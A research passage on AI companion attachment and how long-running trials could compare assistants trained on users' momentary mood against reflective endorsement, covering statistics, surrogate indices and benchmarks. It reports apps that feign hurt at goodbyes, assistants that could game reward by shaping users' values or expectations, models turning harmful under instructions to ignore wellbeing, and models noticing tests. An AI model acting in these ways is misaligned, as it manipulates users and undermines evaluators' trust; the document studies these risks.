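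Grief shows that the change mattered to people, but not that the relationship was good for them, since people also grieve for relationships they were right to leave. De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to AI as a problem in itself, and says it can give people security and make them more resilient. He worries that it leaves them vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

According to Harvard D3, he also argues that companion users show all the signs of attachment in classic attachment theory, but the review that Dolan describes found the evidence insufficient. Settling that dispute would not establish whether people would endorse the attachment on reflection.

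### Considered attachment and manufactured dependence

Companion users have defended their relationships. One user in Lai's collection wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug", and called it "a bond that matters". Another user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the model to a friend of the heart and asked OpenAI to let people choose it again.

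Vera, a 44-year-old American interviewed in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), is in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. She began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She says she never planned to have an AI companion and that the relationship "just kind of happened".

Friendships and marriages often begin unplanned too, and they also change what people want. If an unplanned beginning disqualified an attachment, few human relationships would count. But a friend doesn't usually answer to a company that profits from frequent visits and can change his personality overnight.

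The philosopher John Christman suggested in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she would not resist the way it developed if she paid attention to it. This test separates attachments that look alike from outside. One user might learn that she became attached to her AI companion because it was patient and remembered her worries, and feel no differently about it. Another might learn that hers implied it was hurt whenever she said goodbye, as some companion apps do, and feel used. The second attachment looks much more like a dependence the product created.

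Other signs are what happens when the user tries to stop using the assistant, whether she has kept other relationships she could return to, and whether her opinion changes when the facts do. But a strongly influenced user may also approve of how the assistant influenced her, so Christman's question isn't enough without evidence that the assistant didn't shape.

### Testing an endorsement

The user's own goals from before she started are one source of such evidence. In January, the user with the 30 evenings might have written that she wanted help making up with her sister and would worry if she saw her friends less than twice a week. By December she would be seeing people about once a week, which is a reason to show her the note and ask what changed. The note shouldn't settle the matter, because she may have learned something since. Goals recorded at the start also wouldn't have covered Vera's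 relationship, since she only wanted help with small tasks.

Asking users again after time away from the assistant reduces the influence of recent conversations on their answers. Zhao and colleagues have shown that researchers can persuade many regular ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, and after a similar break users could be asked whether they want their old habits back. Asking too soon could mislead, since missing the assistant on the second day may be little more than the discomfort of a broken routine. Two weeks may also be too short to undo values that formed over a year, and someone with no one else to talk to would be comparing the assistant with having no company at all.

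The retirement of GPT-4o is only an imperfect longer version of this test. Some people still wanted the model back after eight months, but they had been encouraging one another throughout, and not all of them had stopped using it. OpenAI still offered versions of it to software developers, and 量子位 found that a leading campaigner had used GPT-4o two days before publishing the October proposal.

A developer could also show the user the strongest case against her view. For the December user, this might include her January note, her sister's account of the quarrel, and an explanation of how the company trained the assistant. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones. It suggests that people's later decisions may deserve priority when they have thought them through more fully.

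The assistant that may have influenced her should not present the case. Anderson and colleagues recount a reported delusional spiral in which the user asked the chatbot for sanity checks, and those requests became part of the story the two were building. A human or an independent system would be safer, but a persuasive enough opponent could also talk someone out of a good relationship. A fair test would therefore also challenge people who have rejected AI companions and count how many change their minds. If the same presenter can move both groups in either direction, their answers depend more on the presenter's skill than on what they value.

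Comparing users with people who haven't used the assistant can reveal influence that users don't notice in themselves. Researchers would randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, and later ask both groups to judge the same descriptions of a month. In the example, non-users would score the influenced month at 165 and the other at 195, while users would score them at 215 and 165. Kirk and colleagues' trial found a small difference of this kind. People who had talked to warmer models expected to seek more AI companionship in future.

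Such a gap shows that the assistant changed people's values, but it doesn't show which group is right. Users may have learned from experience what others can't imagine, as Paul's vampires claim, and people who have never tried an AI companion may be prejudiced against it. The comparison will also become harder as assistants spread, because people who never use one will increasingly have friends and relatives who do.

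## How long-running evaluations could tell the targets apart

To find out which training target serves people better, researchers would have to build assistants that differ only in what their training rewarded, assign people to them at random, and follow everyone for months. Comparing users with non-users can show an assistant's influence, but not which target is better. The trials of companionship and advice varied an assistant's warmth, topics, memory or availability, but none compared an assistant rewarded for users' momentary mood with one rewarded for the wellbeing they endorse on reflection.

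### Setting up the groups

The design uses three versions of one language model that already follows instructions well. For the mood-trained version, the reward is how much a user's mood rating rises between the start and end of a conversation. For the endorsement-trained version, users look back at a conversation two weeks later, knowing what has happened since, and the reward is whether they say they would want the same kind of help again. The plain version gets neither kind of training. A fourth group of participants uses no AI assistant.

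Few regular users would give up assistants for the trial's six months, so researchers could recruit people who rarely use them and give the fourth group access only after the trial ends. The results would then apply best to new users.

The people whose ratings train the assistants should not take part in the trial, and both assistants should learn from the same number of ratings. Mood ratings are much easier to collect, so a developer who used every available rating would be comparing a well-trained assistant with a poorly trained one.

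Researchers should first run a small pilot to check that the assistants differ. Before their main trials, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations and confirmed that stronger steering made the model seem warmer without making it much less coherent. Here the pilot would test whether the mood-trained version improves mood and whether the endorsement-trained version gets better ratings two weeks later.

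Participants shouldn't know which version they have. All four groups should earn the same for answering surveys, because the trial that paid people to give up AI for two weeks lost more participants from the group it paid less.

### What to measure, and when

| When | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | Standard wellbeing scales, time spent with people, and three goals in each participant's own words |
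| Before and after each conversation | Mood from 0 to 100, then a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| At random moments, for one week a month | Mood at that moment, and who the person is with |
| Throughout | Number and length of conversations |
| After one, three and six months | The scales again, progress on the goals, and regret about past conversations |
| Two weeks after the assistant is switched off | Whether the person wants it back, and whether she would choose the same six months again |

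Ratings taken at random moments matter most to hedonists, because ratings taken only around conversations would miss how much worse reply A, the plain reassurance about the quarrel, makes the user feel during the rest of the day.

To measure regret, researchers can show each participant a few of her conversations, picked at random, and ask what she now wishes the assistant had done. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends surveys of regret and lost self-control as a check on social media feed algorithms. It treats preferences that users state directly as the best evidence of long-term value, but warns that only a fraction of users ever set the controls for stating them. In a trial, researchers can ask every participant about her preferences.

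Each goal needs a description of what would count as progress, so that someone who doesn't know which assistant the participant used can judge the result. If a participant has dropped a goal, the researchers should ask why, because giving up on law school, for example, may be a failure or a good decision.

An easier plan is to ask several kinds of question after every conversation. In amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, users would report how a conversation made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they came for. These questions separate hedonism from desire theory quite well. But users answer them all at the same time, so the answers can't show whether a good evening was part of a good month, and amandango concedes that data over many years would be better.

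### What the standard scales ask

On the World Health Organization's WHO-5, people report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their days full of things that interested them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. The WHO-5 is the closest of the common scales to what hedonists care about, although it relies on people's memory.

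The Satisfaction with Life Scale instead measures how people judge their lives overall. They rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. This fits a desire theory of wellbeing, but most people finish the scale in about a minute, so it doesn't capture informed and unhurried thought.

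The PERMA-Profiler has 23 questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Other questions cover health, negative emotions, loneliness and overall happiness. The topics resemble an objective list, though every answer is the person's own impression.

Kirk and colleagues used an eight-question version of the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale, which asks how often people feel, for example, that they lack companionship or have no one to turn to. The contented man who spends every evening with a chatbot might score as not lonely. A list theorist would therefore also want the Lubben scale, which Kirk and colleagues used too. It asks how many relatives and friends a person hears from regularly and could call on for help.

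Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing groups in a study using the PERMA-Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to the decision at hand. A user who wanted to make up with her sister might do so without her general wellbeing score changing.

### How many people it would take

Researchers can work out the size of the trial from the smallest effect they want to detect. With n people in each of two groups, and wellbeing measured in standard deviations, chance makes the difference between the group averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A real difference d will pass that mark in 80% of trials (80% power) if it equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. So

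d = 2.80 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 6,272 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 25,088 |

Halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. An effect of 0.1 is realistic to plan for, since it is about the size of the fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, if the surveys took each person ten hours over six months, participant payments would come to about £750,000 for a trial able to detect an effect of 0.1 and about £3 million for one able to detect 0.05.

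A trial needs fewer people if it adjusts for their starting scores. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it from 1,568 people per group to 800. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment. With roughly 800 people assigned to warm models and roughly 800 to cold ones, they estimated the effect on emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, the margin would have been about twice as wide.

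Four groups also give six pairs to compare, and testing all six makes a false alarm more likely. A strict correction would raise the required group size from 1,568 to about 2,400. Researchers can avoid most of that increase by naming one main comparison in advance, between the mood-trained and endorsement-trained assistants.

A hedonist may need a far larger trial, because a 0.17-point drop in mood over the rest of the day would cancel an hour of the lift that Kirk and colleagues' warm models gave people. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a drop that small (less than 0.01 standard deviations) would take more than 200,000 people per group. Adjusting for starting mood and averaging many reports from each person would reduce that number, but probably not to one a university could afford to recruit. OpenAI or Google could run such a trial on a small fraction of their users.

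### Six months of real life

People drop out of long trials. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 91% of the participants who had at least one conversation finished, and dropout rates were similar in every group. At that completion rate, a six-month trial would have to recruit about 1,720 people per group to finish with 1,568, but its completion rate would probably be lower.

Uneven dropout between groups damages a trial more than a small sample does. Suppose that 10% of the endorsement-trained group quit because the assistant annoys them, and that their wellbeing is half a standard deviation below that of the people who stay. The average among those who stay is then 0.05 standard deviations too high, which is as large as some of the effects the trial is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who quit, and count them in the group they started in. However,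 including them makes an effect harder to detect. If 40% of people stop using the assistant early on, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations among users shrinks to 0.06 across the group, and detecting it takes about 4,360 people per group.

People's standards for rating their lives can also change. After months with an assistant that always seems to understand her, a user may expect more of her friends and give the same friendship a lower score. To detect such changes, researchers can ask participants to rate the same short description of a fictional person's social life at the start and end of the study. If a participant rates her own social life 7 both times but raises the fictional person's from 6 to 8, she has probably become more lenient in her ratings, and her own social life has probably got worse. Records of whom she saw are less affected because counting visits doesn't require judging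 how good they were.

Participants also affect one another. If two feuding sisters are in different groups and one makes peace, the other's wellbeing improves whichever assistant she has. People in the no-AI group may ask a friend to put a question to her assistant. Assigning whole households or circles of friends to the same version reduces this influence between groups, but people who know each other tend to have similar scores, so each adds less information. With circles of four and a correlation of 0.1 between members, the trial needs 1.3 times as many people as one that assigns people individually. An assistant might also help its user in ways that harm her sister, so researchers could invite a friend or relative of each participant, with that person's consent, to answer a short survey.

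Vulnerable people pose the hardest problem. Excluding anyone with a history of depression would make the trial safer, but it would also remove some of the people for whom the target matters most. Either way, rare harm barely changes a group average. If an assistant made one user in a hundred worse off by one standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore also count how many people get worse by more than a threshold set in advance. Detecting a rise in that share from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group.

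New trials could copy some protections from existing ones. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply before it reached anyone, and estimated that without this filter 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. But if mood training makes an assistant more likely to encourage a bad decision, filtering out those replies hides part of the harm from the trial. Researchers should therefore record every blocked reply and report the number for each version of the assistant. An independent board should be able to stop any group early.

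### Predicting months from days

Developers release new versions too often to run a six-month trial for each one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate long-term effects from short-term results. It needs a set of past users whose short-term measures S, background characteristics X and long-term outcome Y are all on record. From these, researchers learn to predict the outcome:

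index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome among people with short-term results s and characteristics x. The researchers then run a short experiment on the new assistant, calculate the index for every participant, and compare the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average index with the new assistant − average index with the old one

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once researchers know a person's S and X, learning which assistant she used would not improve their prediction of Y. The short-term measures must therefore capture every way the assistant affects Y. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same for past users as for people in the new experiment.

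When these conditions hold, the method can save years. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme and found that an estimate from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, in a commercial setting, an index matched the effect on 18 months of revenue after one month.

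An index based on mood alone can be badly wrong. Suppose that among past users, each extra point of mood after a conversation went with 0.2 points more average daily mood over the next month. Reply A at first leaves the user's mood 20 points higher than reply B, the comforting question about her sister, so the index predicts that A will leave her 4 points better off. In the original example, A left her 8 points worse off. Past users mostly felt better because the assistant had helped them solve something, but A lifts her mood without solving anything.

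Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the ads are informative, but a clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. In the quarrel example, researchers could add whether the user spoke to her sister that week. If the new index gives 0.1 points for each point of mood and 8 points for having spoken, and A makes speaking 50 percentage points less likely than B, the prediction becomes 0.1 × 20 − 8 × 0.5 = −2, which has the right sign but is still far from −8.

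Hidden causes can also bias the index. People with plenty of free time may use an assistant more this week and also be happier in six months, without the first causing the second. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how this leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects, and how a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to cases where such causes are unmeasured.

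Reversals of this kind seem to be uncommon in the technology industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and most thought short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

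The exceptions are closer to the choice between momentary mood and endorsed wellbeing. When Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Flattery is plausibly a similar quality problem, pleasant at first and disappointing later. All these results concern business outcomes such as activity, so even perfect agreement between short-term and long-term results would not show that mood predicts wellbeing.

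Sigerson and colleagues also report that the early value of a long-term measure is hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. A developer who cares about loneliness after six months should probably measure loneliness after two weeks before building a more complex predictor from moods and thumbs-ups. The experts agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, which developers need even to check whether a predictor works. A predictor that worked for one kind of change may fail for another, and it can stop working when a team optimizes for it. For example, a team can raise activity on the seventh day by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

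### Putting later outcomes into training

A developer could use the trial only to decide which version to release, as some critics of wellbeing targets would prefer, or could go further and train on delayed outcomes. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to do this, at increasing cost.

The easiest method to run rewards features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging users to consider another person's view, helping them tolerate uncertainty, or comforting them without endorsing their account of events. A judge model can score each reply immediately, and nobody needs to contact the user later, so the method raises few new privacy concerns. But the features are only guesses about what helps users until someone checks them against how users' lives go. An assistant can also learn to produce them by rote. For example, it might ask a user how her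 sister saw things every time the sister comes up, even after the sister has stolen from her.

A developer could also train a model to predict, from an unfinished conversation, whether the user will later endorse it, and then reward each reply by the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance starts at 0.5, an awkward question might lower it to 0.4 and a thoughtful follow-up raise it to 0.7. A month later the user endorses the conversation, which counts as 1. The three changes give rewards of −0.1, +0.3 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5, the actual outcome minus the starting prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so they help identify useful replies during training without changing which conversations score best overall.

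That protection lasts only while users keep giving real answers. If most users never reply and the developer treats the last prediction as the outcome, the assistant can earn reward for conversations that the predictor overrates, perhaps by ending each one with remarks about personal growth. The predictor also needs thousands of conversations linked to what later happened to the same people, and those records are sensitive.

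The most expensive method compares whole conversations and rewards those followed by less regret or more clarity. It avoids having to decide which reply caused the outcome, but the signal is very noisy because many other things affect users over a month. If one style of conversation improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations, a person who had it will do better than a person who didn't only about 53% of the time. To distinguish that from chance, a developer would need to compare about 2,200 such pairs for each difference in style. If one user in ten answers a follow-up survey, that means contacting about 44,000 people.

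An assistant trained this way could also learn to lower people's expectations so that they regret less, or to shape their values so that they endorse the results. Measuring outcomes that don't depend on a user's approval, such as whether she did what she had planned in January, would make this harder but not impossible, since an assistant can also steer people toward easy goals.

Anderson and colleagues want voluntary follow-ups of this kind to collect as little data as possible. A company could ask for separate consent, store the user's answer with a few scores instead of the full conversation, delete the link between the answer and the scores after a fixed period, and collect nothing about third parties such as the sister. These limits have drawbacks, because volunteers differ from other users and, without the conversations, nobody can go back to find out why a score was misleading.

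### Simulated users and benchmarks

Testing an assistant on simulated users takes hours instead of months and puts no one at risk. HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, tests models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager's worries about her body or pressure in an unhealthy relationship. It scores replies against principles such as protecting users' attention, being honest and supporting their long-term wellbeing. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default. But Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that two-thirds of the 15 models turned harmful when simple instructions told them to disregard users' wellbeing. This shows how easily companies that build products on these models could undo the original developer's choice of target.

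Longer conversations are a harder test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted HumaneBench's criteria for ImpactBench's six-turn conversations. Ten newer models showed the desired behaviour in 64% of these tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 34%. In another ImpactBench conversation, the simulated user complained that her sister had responded to her stress about work with unwanted advice. A test of single replies would have missed how Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers changed. It at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it to compare itself with her sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

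The scores still depend on judgments that experts dispute. When four or five experts rated the same conversations on four of the HumaneBench criteria, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model had helped someone learn step by step. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. The simulated users try to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

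A developer could have the simulated user continue for a month and report her mood each day, but the language model playing her doesn't live through that month. Its reports reflect what people have written about similar months, so they can't reveal an effect that nobody has yet observed. For example, few people would have predicted that two weeks without recipes and work help from ChatGPT could leave them slightly less lonely.

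Simulations are better suited to choosing what to test on people. A company with twenty candidate versions could use them to discard those that discourage users from seeing friends, then put the best two into a real trial. Researchers would need trials of many versions to find out whether benchmark scores also predict wellbeing, since three assistants provide only three data points.

### How to read the results

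The researchers should decide before the trial starts how they will interpret each result, because afterwards nearly anyone could find a measure that supports the view they already held. No result would settle which theory of wellbeing is correct. If people end up happier but more isolated, a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on every number and still disagree about whether those people's lives went better. The table assumes the trial is large enough that "no difference" means any difference is too small to matter.

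| Result after six months | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| The mood-trained group feels better after conversations and at random moments, with no extra regret | Responding to how users feel and what they want now |
| The mood-trained group feels better after conversations but worse over the whole day | Any longer-term target, including a hedonist's total over time |
| The endorsement-trained group has less regret and more progress on its original goals, and still approves after two weeks away | What users would endorse on reflection |
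| The endorsement-trained group approves strongly, but sees fewer friends and has dropped many of its original goals without a clear reason | Goods that don't depend on endorsement, and critics' warning that training can change people's standards |
| The plain version does as well as the endorsement-trained one on every measure | Leaving wellbeing out of the training target |
| The group without AI is less lonely than the other three, but no happier | Goods such as friendship, and less use of assistants whatever their target |
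| No measure differs between the three assistants | Giving users what they ask for, since no target brings a benefit that could justify overriding them |
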